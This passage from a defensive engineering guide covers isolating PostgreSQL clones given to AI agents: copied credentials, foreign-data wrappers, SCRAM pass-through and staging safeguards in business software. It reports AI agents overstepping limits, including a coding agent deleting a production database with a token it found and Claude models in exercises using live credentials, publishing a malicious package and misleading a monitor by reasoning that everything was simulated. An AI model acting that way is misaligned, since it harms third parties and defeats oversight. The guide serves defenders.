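```sql
alter server warehouse
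  options (add updatable 'false', add truncatable 'false');
```

A table's own setting overrides the server's, so a table with `updatable 'true'` still accepts writes even if the server's setting forbids them. Whoever owns the server definition can also change the server's setting back. The clone rejects a forbidden write without contacting the warehouse and gives the agent a clear error.

Dropping all the mappings, including the one for `public`, stops reads as well, but any migration or test that uses `shipments` then fails. Replacing the password in a mapping may not be enough, because postgres_fdw's SCRAM pass-through option ignores that password and reuses the login of whoever connected to the clone. The option requires both servers to store the same hashed secret for the user, and a physical copy has the same secrets as production. Giving the clone's role a new password breaks the match.

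If an agent needs to test changes, pointing the foreign server at a test system is usually the best choice because scripts that use `shipments` still run. However, somebody has to maintain a test warehouse with matching tables. postgres_fdw closes existing connections when the server's definition changes, but a connection used by a transaction in progress stays open until the transaction ends.

Read-only transactions are another option when an agent only investigates a problem. Before PostgreSQL 19, however, a read-only transaction could still change remote data by reading a foreign table that pointed to a view with functions that write (Fujita, 2026, in *pgsql*). postgres_fdw now makes the remote transaction read-only too, but PostgreSQL's developers didn't add the fix to older versions. Fujita suggests dblink for users who relied on the old behaviour, so a read-only transaction doesn't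 protect against dblink calls.

A superuser on the clone can reverse all of the four controls except the read-only account in the warehouse, because the warehouse enforces that one. If production only reads from the warehouse, the shop can give production a read-only account, and every later clone inherits the restriction. Otherwise someone has to replace the mapping in each clone. A remote function that runs with its owner's privileges may still write, so the account shouldn't have permission to call one.

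The agent can still read live customer data through this account, including records newer than the clone. If the shop masked names and addresses in the clone's own tables, `shipments` would still show the real ones. The queries also compete with the warehouse's own work. PostgreSQL accepts 100 connections by default, and postgres_fdw keeps its connection open until the session ends. About 100 idle agent sessions that had each read `shipments` once could therefore leave the warehouse's own software unable to connect.

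## Credentials copied with the data and what AI agents do with them

A clone inherits other working credentials besides the warehouse password in the shop's user mapping. A job or trigger uses its key for one fixed purpose, but an agent that reads the same key can use it for anything the issuer permits. Deleting the clone doesn't disable a key that somebody has already copied elsewhere.

### Where a clone keeps secrets

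| Place | Who can read it in the clone | Does a logical dump carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger definitions and function code | Any role that can connect | Yes |
| Options of a foreign server | Any role that can connect | Yes |
| pg_cron commands | The job's owner, superusers and roles with `bypassrls` | Yes, from the database that contains pg_cron |
| Subscription connection strings | Superusers | Only if a superuser makes the dump |
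| User mappings | Superusers, and the mapped role if it may use the foreign server | Yes, if the role making the dump can read them |
| Supabase Vault | Roles with access to its decrypted view | Only in encrypted form |
| Password hashes of database roles | Superusers | Not with `pg_dump`, but `pg_dumpall` includes them by default |
| Application tables | Any role that may read the table | Yes |

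None of these limits restricts an agent that a developer has made a superuser.

Credentials in trigger definitions are easy to overlook because the definitions look like code. When a customer builds a webhook on the dashboard and clicks "Add secret key", Supabase saves the project's secret key in the trigger's definition. That key also gives access to the project's data through its web API and bypasses row-level security, so an agent could use a key meant for one webhook to rewrite production's tables. A copied trigger still contains production's key after a restore. Supabase lists API keys among the things a restore doesn't transfer, but this applies only to the project's own settings.

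For foreign tables, the PostgreSQL manual tells administrators to put the user name and password in the user mapping, which fewer roles can read, rather than in the foreign server's options. Some wrappers for web services accept an API key among the server's options, where any role can see it.

pg_cron can leave a second copy of a key. Each run adds a row to `cron.job_run_details` with the full text of the command, so a key in that text remains there after someone deletes the job.

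A search by column name finds many of the keys in ordinary tables:

```sql
select table_schema, table_name, column_name
from information_schema.columns
where column_name ~* 'token|secret|api_?key|passw|credential|webhook'
  and table_schema not in ('pg_catalog', 'information_schema');
```

A search by column name misses keys inside a JSON column with a name like `settings`. Searching a text dump for key prefixes, such as `sk_live_` for Stripe's live keys, finds those and also covers triggers and functions. Neither search finds encrypted values.

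### Tokens that belong to customers

Suppose the shop lets business customers connect their accounting software. For each connection, the shop stores an OAuth refresh token in a database table. OAuth is a standard way for one service to act on a user's account in another, and the refresh token lets the shop get new short-lived access tokens without asking the customer for permission again.

Many services issue a new refresh token at each use and cancel the old one. If the clone's application refreshes a copied token for an accounting service, the clone receives the replacement, and production gets an error when it next tries the old token. Some services treat that second attempt as a sign of theft and cancel both tokens. The customer then has to reconnect the account.

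The shop may also store webhook addresses that business customers registered to receive updates about their orders. Shops commonly sign these updates with a secret shared with the customer, and the clone has that secret too. A test order in the clone can therefore produce an update that passes the customer's signature check.

### What Vault's encryption protects

Supabase's Vault stores secrets in encrypted form, and the server decrypts them when a query reads the `vault.decrypted_secrets` view. A stolen dump therefore exposes only the encrypted values, but anyone with an SQL connection and a suitable role can read the decrypted ones.

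If the shop stores its payment key in Vault, a query on this view returns the live key after a physical restore, because the restore also copies the root key. After a logical restore, the application may fail because it can't decrypt the payment key, so a developer has a good reason to transfer the root key by hand. That makes every secret in Vault readable again. Creating new Vault entries with test values would also fix the error.

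A logical restore doesn't protect keys that were never in Vault. If the shop added its project's key through the dashboard, the dump contains the key in plain text inside the trigger.

An agent that can't read Vault can still use the secrets there. In Supabase's recommended set-up, the trigger's function is `security definer`, so it runs with its owner's rights. Without this, inserts by the application's ordinary roles would fail, because those roles can't read Vault. When an agent with one of these roles inserts a row, the function sends a request containing the key, which the agent never sees.

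### Passwords that returned with a backup

A physical backup also contains the password hashes of the database's roles as they were on the day of the backup. Supabase's *Fixed stale database credentials left behind after a restore* (2026) explains that a physical restore replaces the whole data directory, including `pg_authid`, the catalog that holds these hashes. If the shop had changed a leaked password on 10 July and restored the 5 July backup on 20 July, the leaked password would have worked again.

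Supabase already had a step that reapplied the current credentials, but ran it only when a restore was part of making a clone, not when it restored a project in place or resumed a paused one. Since the fix on 30 July, Supabase runs the step after every physical restore. Logical backups didn't have the problem because Supabase makes them with `--no-role-passwords`, which leaves out the password hashes.

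The same fix removed one way that clones could lose data. Before the fix, if reapplying the credentials failed too many times after an ordinary restore, Supabase's software could mark an unrelated, finished clone as failed. A later stray request could then overwrite that clone's data.

A company that restores its own backups has no such step unless it writes one. Its clone accepts whatever passwords were valid when the backup was made, perhaps including those of people who have since left. API keys stored in tables also revert to their old values, which is harmless if the issuer has revoked the old keys.

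### Logging in to the warehouse without a stored password

SCRAM pass-through, which can let a clone into the warehouse without a stored password, is new in PostgreSQL 18. The option is called `use_scram_passthrough`.

SCRAM lets a client prove that it knows a password without sending it. The main steps are:

```
SaltedPassword = PBKDF2(password, salt, iterations)
ClientKey      = HMAC(SaltedPassword, "Client Key")
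StoredKey      = SHA-256(ClientKey)
Proof          = ClientKey XOR HMAC(StoredKey, login messages)
```

PBKDF2 and HMAC are standard functions that mix a secret with other data in a way that is impractical to reverse. The salt is a random value that gives two users with the same password different hashes. The server stores the salt, the number of iterations and `StoredKey`. When a client sends its proof, the server computes the HMAC part itself and cancels it with a second XOR to recover `ClientKey`. If the hash of `ClientKey` matches `StoredKey`, the password was right.

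So the server obtains `ClientKey` from every successful login, though it never receives the password. When pass-through is on, postgres_fdw uses `ClientKey` to compute a new proof for the warehouse. According to EnterpriseDB's *PostgreSQL 18* (2025), the client must have logged in to the clone with SCRAM, the warehouse must require SCRAM, and both servers must hold the same hash, salt and iteration count for the user.

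If production uses pass-through, a physical copy already meets the last condition. An agent that logs in to the clone as `shop_app` with the unchanged password can then reach the warehouse if the network allows it. If the clone trusts local connections without a password, it has no `ClientKey` to pass on, and the login to the warehouse fails.

In draft text for the manual, PostgreSQL developers stress that the stored secrets must be identical, "not merely the same password". Setting the same password again in the clone therefore breaks the match, because PostgreSQL normally generates a new salt.

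Processes that start without a client login can't use pass-through. In August 2026 PostgreSQL began to reject the option for subscriptions for this reason, and pg_cron jobs in background-worker mode have the same limitation. The option can be on the foreign server or on a user mapping. In May 2026 PostgreSQL changed the order of precedence so that the mapping wins, which means that switching the option off on the server may leave it on for one role. This query, run as a superuser, shows both:

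```sql
select m.srvname, m.usename, s.srvoptions, m.umoptions
from pg_user_mappings m
join pg_foreign_server s on s.oid = m.srvid;
```

Matching hashes are also a risk when pass-through is off. A mailing-list thread in Postgres Pro's *SCRAM pass-through authentication for postgres_fdw* quotes the SCRAM standard's warning that an attacker who has the stored hashes and observes one login can impersonate that user on every server with the same password, salt and iteration count. The reviewer who quoted it was uneasy about giving people a reason to copy hashes between servers.

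A physical clone copies every role's SCRAM password verifier. If a developer logs in to the clone with a production password, whoever controls the clone's server can calculate `ClientKey` and log in to production as that developer. An agent is unlikely to attempt this, but an outsider who broke into a neglected clone might. Changing every role's password on the clone before anybody logs in removes the risk.

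### Why masking and rotation leave gaps

Many teams mask a clone's personal data by replacing names, addresses and phone numbers with invented ones. A masking tool usually works through a list of columns chosen to protect privacy. The list will include `customers.email` but may well omit `integrations.access_token`, since a token doesn't look like personal data. The tool changes only table rows, so it leaves trigger definitions and user mappings as they were.

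A live key can undo the masking. The shop's `customers` table probably still contains the ID that the payment company assigned to each customer, because the application's tests depend on it. An agent with the payment key can look up that ID and get the customer's real name and email address.

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and revoking the old one. Suppose a clone made on Monday contains payment key A. On Tuesday the shop moves production to key B and revokes A, so the key in the clone stops working. On Wednesday night a scheduled refresh copies production again and gives the clone key B, which works. The refresh also overwrites any test key that somebody put in the clone by hand, so every refresh has to include a step that replaces the production key with a test key.

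Rotation is still worth doing because it disables the copies in old backups and forgotten clones. A longer-lasting fix is to move the payment key from the database to the application's deployment settings, so that it isn't copied with the data. The shop can't move its customers' OAuth tokens out as easily, but it can encrypt them with a key that only the production application has.

### An agent that found a token in staging

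According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the AI coding agent Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. Cursor was reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a task in staging, the environment developers use for testing.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, gives its account of the deletion in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete a database, but it treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

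The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, while the dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to the API.

No clone was involved, but staging is supposed to give the same protection as a clone. That protection failed here because the agent could reach a token that was valid in production. If a clone kept such a token in a table, an agent would have to search even less to find it.

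### When the agent believes nothing is real

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied a related failure in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. The assessment covers four incidents during security exercises where Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems. Claude was told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet.

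In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a route to the internet. It tried to use credentials for payment processors, then published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

The model correctly treated the exercise as a simulation, but it also treated systems outside the exercise as simulated. An agent in a clone could make the same mistake. Its instructions correctly describe the database as a copy, but the keys and addresses in it belong to live services.

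Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with changes:

- Adding signs that the internet was real made the model mention the possibility more often, but it carried on about as often as before.
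- A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload every time, although in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.
- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, it acted against the target 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the target's system that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

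This suggests that a warning in a clone should state which services the agent may not use, since saying that the services are real may change little about what the agent does. The warning should also appear when the agent tries to use one of them, for example in the error message from a blocked request, because a sentence at the start of a long session may have lost much of its effect by then.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke harm. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described some part of its surroundings as fake.

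An agent's reasoning that its actions are only simulated can mislead a monitor as well as the agent itself. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50%. A platform that monitors agents in clones should therefore judge the requests they make, regardless of what they write about working on a copy.

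### Routine tasks in a weakened sandbox

Security exercises don't show what a model does in ordinary work, because the model is told to attack something. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models were given routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Each test had bait outside the sandbox that would have helped with the task. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, there are 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service, and the instructions may add urgency but never give the model permission to leave the sandbox.

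Recent models reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but rarely used what they found. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the release of Anthropic's newest model. For that release, the company reported how often models used outside credentials or files, apparently in the same test.

| Model | Used credentials or files from outside | Used them without reasonable authorisation |
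|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

This is a large improvement within a few model generations. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68% to 96% when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access.

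None of these tests or incidents involved a database clone, where the rates could be higher or lower. They could be lower because the scenarios contained deliberate temptations, whereas most tasks in a clone give an agent no reason to touch a payment key. They could also be higher, since an agent in a clone may find the key in a table it has permission to read, while an agent in Siren had to cross a boundary to reach the bait.

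Even a low rate adds up on a busy platform. Suppose a platform makes 200 clones a day and one session in a hundred gives the agent a real temptation to use a live key. An agent would then use one about every 16 days at a rate of 3.1%, or five or six times a week at 39%.

### Four ways to deal with a copied secret

| Remedy | What an agent can still do | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the secret | Nothing with that key | Code that can run without the service |
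| Substitute a test-mode key | Anything the service allows in test mode | A test mode, and matching test data |
| Issue a short-lived key for each clone | Anything the key permits, until it expires | An issuer that can create and revoke keys automatically |
| Keep the real key in a proxy | Anything the proxy forwards to the live service | A proxy with carefully written rules |

Deleting the keys is the simplest remedy, but PostgreSQL can keep old versions of rows in the table's files until it cleans them up. Supabase warns customers against trying to recover deleted data from these old versions with extensions such as pageinspect. On a company's own server, a superuser could recover a deleted key this way. Running `VACUUM FULL` rewrites the table without the old versions. An agent that can create branches or restore them to an earlier time could also get a copy that still contains the keys,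 so it shouldn't have that access to the hosting service.

A test-mode key keeps more of the application working. With a Stripe test key, the shop's billing job runs without moving money. However, the customer identifiers copied from production don't exist in test mode, so the job will fail for every customer until somebody creates test customers and puts their identifiers into the clone. Smaller services, such as the shop's courier, may have no test mode.

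Short-lived keys suit systems that the shop controls. For an agent that needs to read shipments, the warehouse's administrator could create a role for one clone:

```sql
create role clone_0417 login password '<random password>'
  valid until '2026-12-05 18:00+00';
grant select on shipments to clone_0417;
```

If somebody forgets the clone, its password stops working that evening, and the warehouse's log shows which clone made each connection. PostgreSQL checks the expiry only at login, so an existing connection can stay open after the password expires. Railway takes a similar approach for AI tools that connect to its hosted server for agents. The user chooses the projects, Railway issues short-lived tokens, and no token stays on disk. An expiry time limits only how long a key works, so a live payment key that lasts an hour can still charge every customer within that hour.

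With a proxy, the agent never receives the key. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a credential broker outside the agent's environment, which adds the secret to approved requests as they leave. Storing the key in a secrets manager doesn't achieve this if the key is then passed to the environment, where the agent's code can read it. Anthropic likewise reasons that credentials kept out of a sandbox can't be stolen from it.

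However, a proxy that hides a key from an agent can still let the agent make real changes through the service. If the proxy adds a live payment key to a request to charge a card, the payment company charges the card. For a clone, the proxy should hold a test key or forward only requests that read data. The design also assumes that the agent's environment starts without secrets. A physical copy includes the secrets stored in the original, so somebody still has to delete or replace them.

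The shop would need to replace some credentials and remove others. It can replace the payment key with a test key and the warehouse login with an expiring read-only role. It should remove the courier's key and have a substitute function respond to the trigger. It should also remove the customers' accounting tokens, because it can't issue test versions of them and a single refresh from the clone could disconnect a customer.

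## How business software keeps a test copy from acting

Companies were testing software on copies of live systems long before they gave clones to AI agents. A copied payroll or accounting system contains the live system's schedules, addresses and passwords, so software makers have had to decide what a copy may do when it starts. Some switch off known connections one by one, while others pause background work or block the network.

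### Copies that contacted real people

In June 2010, a staging server for Launchpad, a site where programmers develop software together, emailed real users for several days. In *Staging codehosting email going out to the real world*, Jeroen (2010) wrote that only five users were affected, and put this down to luck. The problem was already known but nobody had fixed it, and Jeroen had assumed that somebody had a good reason for letting staging send email. The team turned off the scheduled job responsible and apologised. They also filed a critical bug to stop all outgoing email from the server, because turning off one job would not stop others from sending email.

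SQLServerCentral's *The Test Mistake* describes a larger accident, in which the writer sent thousands of emails to customers while testing software on a copy of a production database. The writer had forgotten to replace the customers' email addresses. Because the other data was also real, the emails looked like extra messages about the customers' accounts, and few complained.

This evidence is anecdotal, a mailing-list message and one person's recollection, and can't show how often such accidents happen. The second case suggests that some go unrecorded because the realistic data that makes a copy useful for testing also makes its emails look genuine.

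A copy can also do harm by receiving email. Coopdevs' *Archiving Mail Servers* warns that if a test copy fetches messages from production's mailbox, production loses them. A customer's complaint could then end up in a test database that nobody reads.

### Odoo's list of things to switch off

Odoo is open-source business software for sales, accounting, stock and payroll. It stores its data in PostgreSQL. Odoo's *Neutralized database* defines a neutralized database as a test copy with risky features switched off, including scheduled actions, outgoing email, bank synchronisation, payment providers and delivery methods. A red banner marks the copy on screen.

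Odoo is made up of modules, and each module can supply its own clean-up instructions. Apengu (2026), in *Copying Production Odoo to Staging Without Emailing Your Customers*, quotes the code that runs them. It works like this:

1. Odoo lists the installed modules.
2. It looks in each module's folder for a file called `data/neutralize.sql`.
3. If the file exists, Odoo runs its SQL on the copy. If it doesn't, Odoo goes on to the next module without a warning.
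4. Odoo logs that neutralisation has finished, however many modules had a file.

The file for the base module, which every Odoo database has, does five things:

- It deactivates the outgoing mail servers.
- It adds a dummy mail server with an address that can't work.
- It deactivates every scheduled job except a database clean-up.
- It replaces the addresses of webhooks with a line of text.
- It sets a flag called `database.is_neutralized`.

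The dummy mail server prevents Odoo from sending mail through a server set outside the database. An administrator can name a mail server in the command that starts Odoo, and Odoo uses it if the database has no active one. With the dummy in place, sending fails with an error.

Apengu counts 76 such files in Odoo's free edition, and the paid edition has more. Among other things, they replace credentials for the delivery company UPS, the WhatsApp token and the number under which a Belgian employer files official declarations. Debian's copy of the mail module's *neutralize.sql* from Odoo 18 also stops the test database from fetching email and empties its queue of delayed push notifications.

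Neither that file nor the one in the base module deletes ordinary emails waiting to be sent. These emails stay in the copy, and they may go out if a developer turns a mail server and the sending job back on for a test.

Apengu works for Skysize, a hosting company that sells automatic neutralisation, but rates Odoo's own coverage as good. The gaps are mostly in modules that other people write. Suppose the invented shop runs on Odoo and its developers wrote a courier module three years ago. Unless they also wrote a `neutralize.sql`, the copy keeps the courier's address and key, and the log looks the same as after a complete clean-up. The missing file could be short:

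```sql
update courier_account
set endpoint = 'https://courier.invalid',
    api_key = 'none', enabled = false;
delete from courier_outbox;
```

The file changes the key as well as the switch because developers often turn a connection back on to test it.

Odoo's automated actions are another gap. They can run when a user creates or changes a record, and some contain Python code that calls an outside service. The base module's file disables webhook actions but not those that run code. Time-based actions stop along with the scheduled jobs, but code actions triggered by record changes still run as soon as a tester edits a record.

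An administrator can look for gaps by running the `neutralize` command with the `--stdout` option, which prints the SQL without running it. Any installed module that added no SQL to the output needs a closer look. A faulty file is easier to notice than a missing one, because a single error stops the whole run and Odoo reports that the database is not neutralised.

### Which copies start in a safe state

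Whether a copy of an Odoo database is neutralised depends on how someone makes it, although Odoo's documentation describes every testing database as neutralised. Odoo.sh, the company's hosting service for developers, neutralises staging and development databases automatically. On Odoo Online, a customer who duplicates a database has to tick a box marked "For testing purposes". According to Odoo's *Command-line interface (CLI)*, the commands for loading a dump and duplicating a database neutralise the result only if the user adds `-n`. Copying the database with PostgreSQL's own tools, or branching it, bypasses Odoo's code completely.

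A test copy may start running jobs before anyone opens it. An Odoo server started without the `--database` option runs scheduled jobs in every database available to it. A developer who loads a production dump where an existing test server can access it could therefore start the billing jobs copied from production just by loading the file.

Discourse, an open-source forum program, stops email to everyone except staff after any restore, so that the administrator can check the site first. This protection did nothing for nearly three years, and nobody complained. A developer explains in *All email disabled after restoring backup?* that Discourse changed the email setting before the restore, which then overwrote it with the value from the backup.

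The developers fixed this in February 2019 by changing the setting after the restore. Discourse keeps Sidekiq, the program that runs its background tasks, switched off during a restore, so the old emails cannot be sent before the setting changes. But after this fix, restoring a site that had turned off all email turned staff email back on. The developers corrected that in April 2019, according to Polymech's *Commit Graph*, a copy of the project's change log.

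The Plugin People's *How to disable mail sending and processing during a backup restore* lists start-up options that stop Atlassian's software from sending and fetching email. These options are kept outside the database, so a restore can't overwrite them, but somebody has to remember to set them.

The safe default is also a drawback when the restored site is meant to go live. In *Users not receiving emails after a restore*, an administrator searched the forum and even debugged the code to learn why new users weren't getting their confirmation emails. Discourse was displaying a banner about the setting, but it also showed those users a message saying that an email had been sent. The default still seems worth keeping, since an administrator can turn email back on but can't recall a message sent to every member.

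Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, made a similar choice for its sandboxes, the copies customers use for testing. Apex Hours' *Understanding Email Deliverability Settings in Salesforce* explains that, since the Spring '13 release, new and refreshed sandboxes send only system messages such as password resets. Sandboxes from before that release allowed all email by default, according to Tectonic's *Salesforce Email Deliverability Settings*.

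When a customer copies a Dynamics 365 environment, Microsoft puts the copy into administration mode, which lets only administrators sign in, and disables background operations such as workflows and synchronisation with Exchange mailboxes. Flows, Microsoft's newer automated workflows, also start disabled, and their connections to other services have to be set up again. The administrator reviews the copy before turning background operations back on.

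SAP software runs finance and payroll at many large companies, and the way to keep a test copy from acting depends on the tool. In 2007, a user named Vijay asked on an SAP forum how to stop a scheduled payroll run from also starting in a test copy. Another user suggested starting the copy without background processes, deleting or unreleasing the unwanted jobs, and only then allowing background work. This is the same approach as starting a PostgreSQL clone without pg_cron.

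### Who has to know every route

The email settings in Discourse and Salesforce work because the makers know how their software sends email, but the settings don't cover other ways a copy can affect outside systems. In *Disabling email on backup restore*, Discourse users pointed out that a restored copy could still call webhooks and delete messages from production's mailbox after reading them. They asked for an "isolation mode" that would block every action with a permanent effect on outside systems.

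A developer agreed that this would be useful and posted a plugin of a few lines that turns off webhooks and mailbox reading after a restore. The standard restore still doesn't do this, because Discourse has no way to show administrators what it has disabled and let them easily turn everything back on. Another user later published an extended version that also disables all email and requires visitors to log in.

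Salesforce also changes some email addresses. *Sandbox creation and use*, a help page from the software company Sage, mentions that users' email addresses in a sandbox contain `.invalid`, which has to be removed before they can receive a password reset. Because the changed addresses don't work, email sent through a route that someone forgot to disable can't reach those users either.

For Dynamics, Microsoft gives the administrator a checklist of connections to disable or redirect, including mailboxes, SharePoint sites, plug-ins and scripts in web pages. The administrator needs the checklist because plug-ins and custom workflow code keep running in administration mode, according to Microsoft, even with background operations disabled. An administrator who edits a record to test the copy could set off a plug-in that calls a live service, much as an agent's `UPDATE` sets off a webhook trigger.

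SAP's *Isolation* describes how Landscape Management, a tool for copying and managing SAP systems, blocks all outgoing TCP connections from any machine that runs a copy. Connections within the copied system stay open, and the administrator can allow others by host and port.

Blocking connections by default, as SAP's tool does, is much safer than Odoo's design when people don't know everything a copy contains. If nobody lists the courier module in Odoo, the copy sends the courier real requests. In SAP's tool, a request to an unlisted courier address fails, and a tester finds out. However, somebody has to open the connections that a test needs.

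The block also has to be in place at the right time. SAP's *What's the news?* (2022) gives this order for refreshing an existing test system with the cloud version of the tool:

1. Export the test system's own connection settings.
2. Restore production's backup over the test database.
3. Install the licence and isolate the network.
4. Start the application server.
5. Clean up the copied configuration and import the saved settings.

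The export and import prevent the problem the shop had when its nightly refresh replaced a test payment key with production's live one. Here the test system gets its own settings back after each refresh, and the network is closed while it briefly runs with production's settings.

The order in SAP's *System Refresh Template Steps* is less reassuring. The tool closes the network at step 36 and reopens it at step 45, just before starting the copied database, but doesn't restore the saved settings until step 49. According to the isolation page, administrators can keep the block or require confirmation before it's lifted, so the order may depend on the version and the options chosen. Anyone relying on the block should check when it ends. They may also need to replace the tool soon, because Broadcom, which sells a competing product, says SAP will retire it in 2027.

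### Messages that wait for the pause to end

Pausing a copy leaves its queued work in place. Microsoft warns that a Dynamics copy may contain unsent posts for Yammer, a social network for companies. These posts don't appear in the list of system jobs, and the copy publishes them when the administrator turns background operations back on. If the copy is still connected to production's Yammer network, employees may see the posts twice. Microsoft advises redirecting the connection to a test network before turning background operations back on.

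A pause can also end unintentionally. In SAP, the program BTCTRNS1 suspends background jobs and BTCTRNS2 releases them. SAP's *Suspended jobs are released after client copy/system refresh* describes a case in which an administrator suspended the jobs before an upgrade and later copied a client, which is a self-contained part of an SAP system. The copying released the jobs, although nobody had run BTCTRNS2.

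An administrator should empty the queues and replace the addresses while the copy is still paused, and check the jobs again after any further copying.

### How software recognises a copy

Microsoft's SQL Server automatically stops some database copies from sending messages. Its Service Broker feature passes messages between databases and uses a unique identifier to deliver them. A restored copy keeps the original's identifier. According to Microsoft's *Managing Service Broker Identities*, two databases with the same identifier can't both have message delivery switched on in the same instance (a single running SQL Server). If an administrator attaches a duplicate, SQL Server turns off delivery in the new database, and its outgoing messages stay in a queue. Farooq (2012) restored a sample database beside the original and found that the copy had the same identifier and that its Service Broker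 was off.

The comparison doesn't extend to other servers, where most test copies are. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the default there. According to *RESTORE Statements*, message delivery is disabled unless the administrator adds `ENABLE_BROKER`, but according to the older page on identities, a restore leaves the delivery status unchanged. Farooq's test can't settle this because both databases were on one instance. The `is_broker_enabled` column in `sys.databases` shows whether delivery is enabled in a particular copy. An administrator can also restore with `NEW_BROKER`, which gives the copy its own identifier and removes the conversations it inherited.

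Hosted services can identify a test copy more easily because they create it themselves, as Salesforce does with sandboxes and Microsoft does with Dynamics copies. Discourse treats every restore as a possible test, without distinguishing test copies from recovered sites.

Odoo's flag records that neutralisation has run, but setting it doesn't neutralise anything. Van Loon, who had copied a database by hand and worked out that the flag was missing, wondered on Odoo's forum whether adding it would make the copy safe. It wouldn't, because the other four changes in the base module's file would still be missing. Someone replied with a recommendation to run the `neutralize` command.

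| Software | State after copying | Who has to know the outgoing routes | How it recognises a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odoo | Neutralised on Odoo.sh, otherwise on request | The author of each module | The hosting service makes it, or a user asks for neutralisation |
| SQL Server's Service Broker | Delivery off for a duplicate on the same instance; sources conflict for other servers | Microsoft, for Service Broker messages only | A duplicate identifier on the same instance |
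| Salesforce | Only system email | Salesforce, for email only | Salesforce makes the sandbox |
| Dynamics 365 | Background operations off, plug-ins still running | The administrator | Microsoft makes the copy |
| SAP Landscape Management | Outgoing connections blocked, though sources differ on how long | The administrator, for permitted connections only | The tool makes the copy |
| Discourse | No email except to staff | Discourse for email, the administrator for the rest | It treats every restore alike |

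### What carries over to a database clone

Odoo's developers can write SQL that disables its mail servers because they know which table lists them. PostgreSQL has no such information about the shop's tables. A trigger that adds up an order's total and a trigger that books a courier are both functions that run after an update. Neon can drop a branch's inherited subscriptions because PostgreSQL defines what a subscription is, but it can't identify the courier trigger in the same way.

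The shop can still borrow Odoo's practice of keeping the clean-up SQL with the code that makes it necessary. Whoever adds the courier webhook would write the SQL that disables it in the same change. The shop could also improve on Odoo by requiring a clean-up file from every component and stopping the clean-up if one is missing. A component with nothing to clean up would have an empty file, to show that somebody had considered whether it needed any SQL.

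Clean-up SQL is enough for Odoo's jobs because they run in a separate program from the database server. An administrator can start the database, run the SQL and then start Odoo. The same SQL would run too late for pg_cron and subscriptions, which start with the database server.

A clone of an application's database needs protection in both the application and the database. Odoo's standard files deal with Odoo's own scheduled jobs, so a pg_cron job that the shop added directly to PostgreSQL would keep running. Turning off only pg_cron leaves Odoo's jobs ready to start when an agent launches the application. An agent that only runs SQL doesn't trigger Odoo's automated actions, because those depend on Odoo's Python code. A test that uses only SQL may therefore be a poor guide to what the same clone will do once the application is running.

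An agent connected through SQL doesn't see Odoo's web pages, so the banners there can't warn it that the database is a test copy. It could read the `database.is_neutralized` flag, but the flag can be `true` even when a courier module has no clean-up file and may still be active.

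## Configuring a clone before an agent may write to it

A flag like Odoo's shows that somebody ran a clean-up, but an administrator also has to close several routes to the outside before an agent writes to the clone. The order matters because some of these routes open as soon as the server starts.

1. Block all outgoing connections from the clone.
2. Start the server with its job and replication workers off.
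3. Neutralise the catalogs and tables: sending functions, scheduled jobs, subscriptions, foreign servers and queued tasks.
4. Replace the secrets, then open the network to any test services that the agent needs.
5. Create the agent's role.
6. Test the clone while logged in as that role.
7. Give the agent the connection string.

The network block comes first because it also covers side effects that nobody has found yet. The worker settings must also be in place before the first start, and they help if the network block has a gap.

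Step 3 starts with the sending functions because the clean-up could otherwise cause a side effect itself. For example, replacing a key in a settings table could fire a webhook.

The clone's network stays completely closed until the secrets have been removed, because a test service and a live one can share an address. Stripe, for example, uses the same host for both and tells them apart by the API key, so a network rule that allows test payments also allows live ones if the clone still has a live key.

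The agent's role doesn't exist in production, so no copied password works for it and the agent can't log in during the clean-up. The tests must run as that role because a superuser passes every permission check. If a test fails, the agent still can't log in.

### Outgoing rules and incoming allow lists

A clone's egress rule should deny all traffic by default and allow only named test services, each by address and port. A list of forbidden addresses is weaker because it would miss a service added after the list was written, such as a new delivery tracker. OpenAI similarly advises allowing traffic only to approved endpoints from environments where agents run code.

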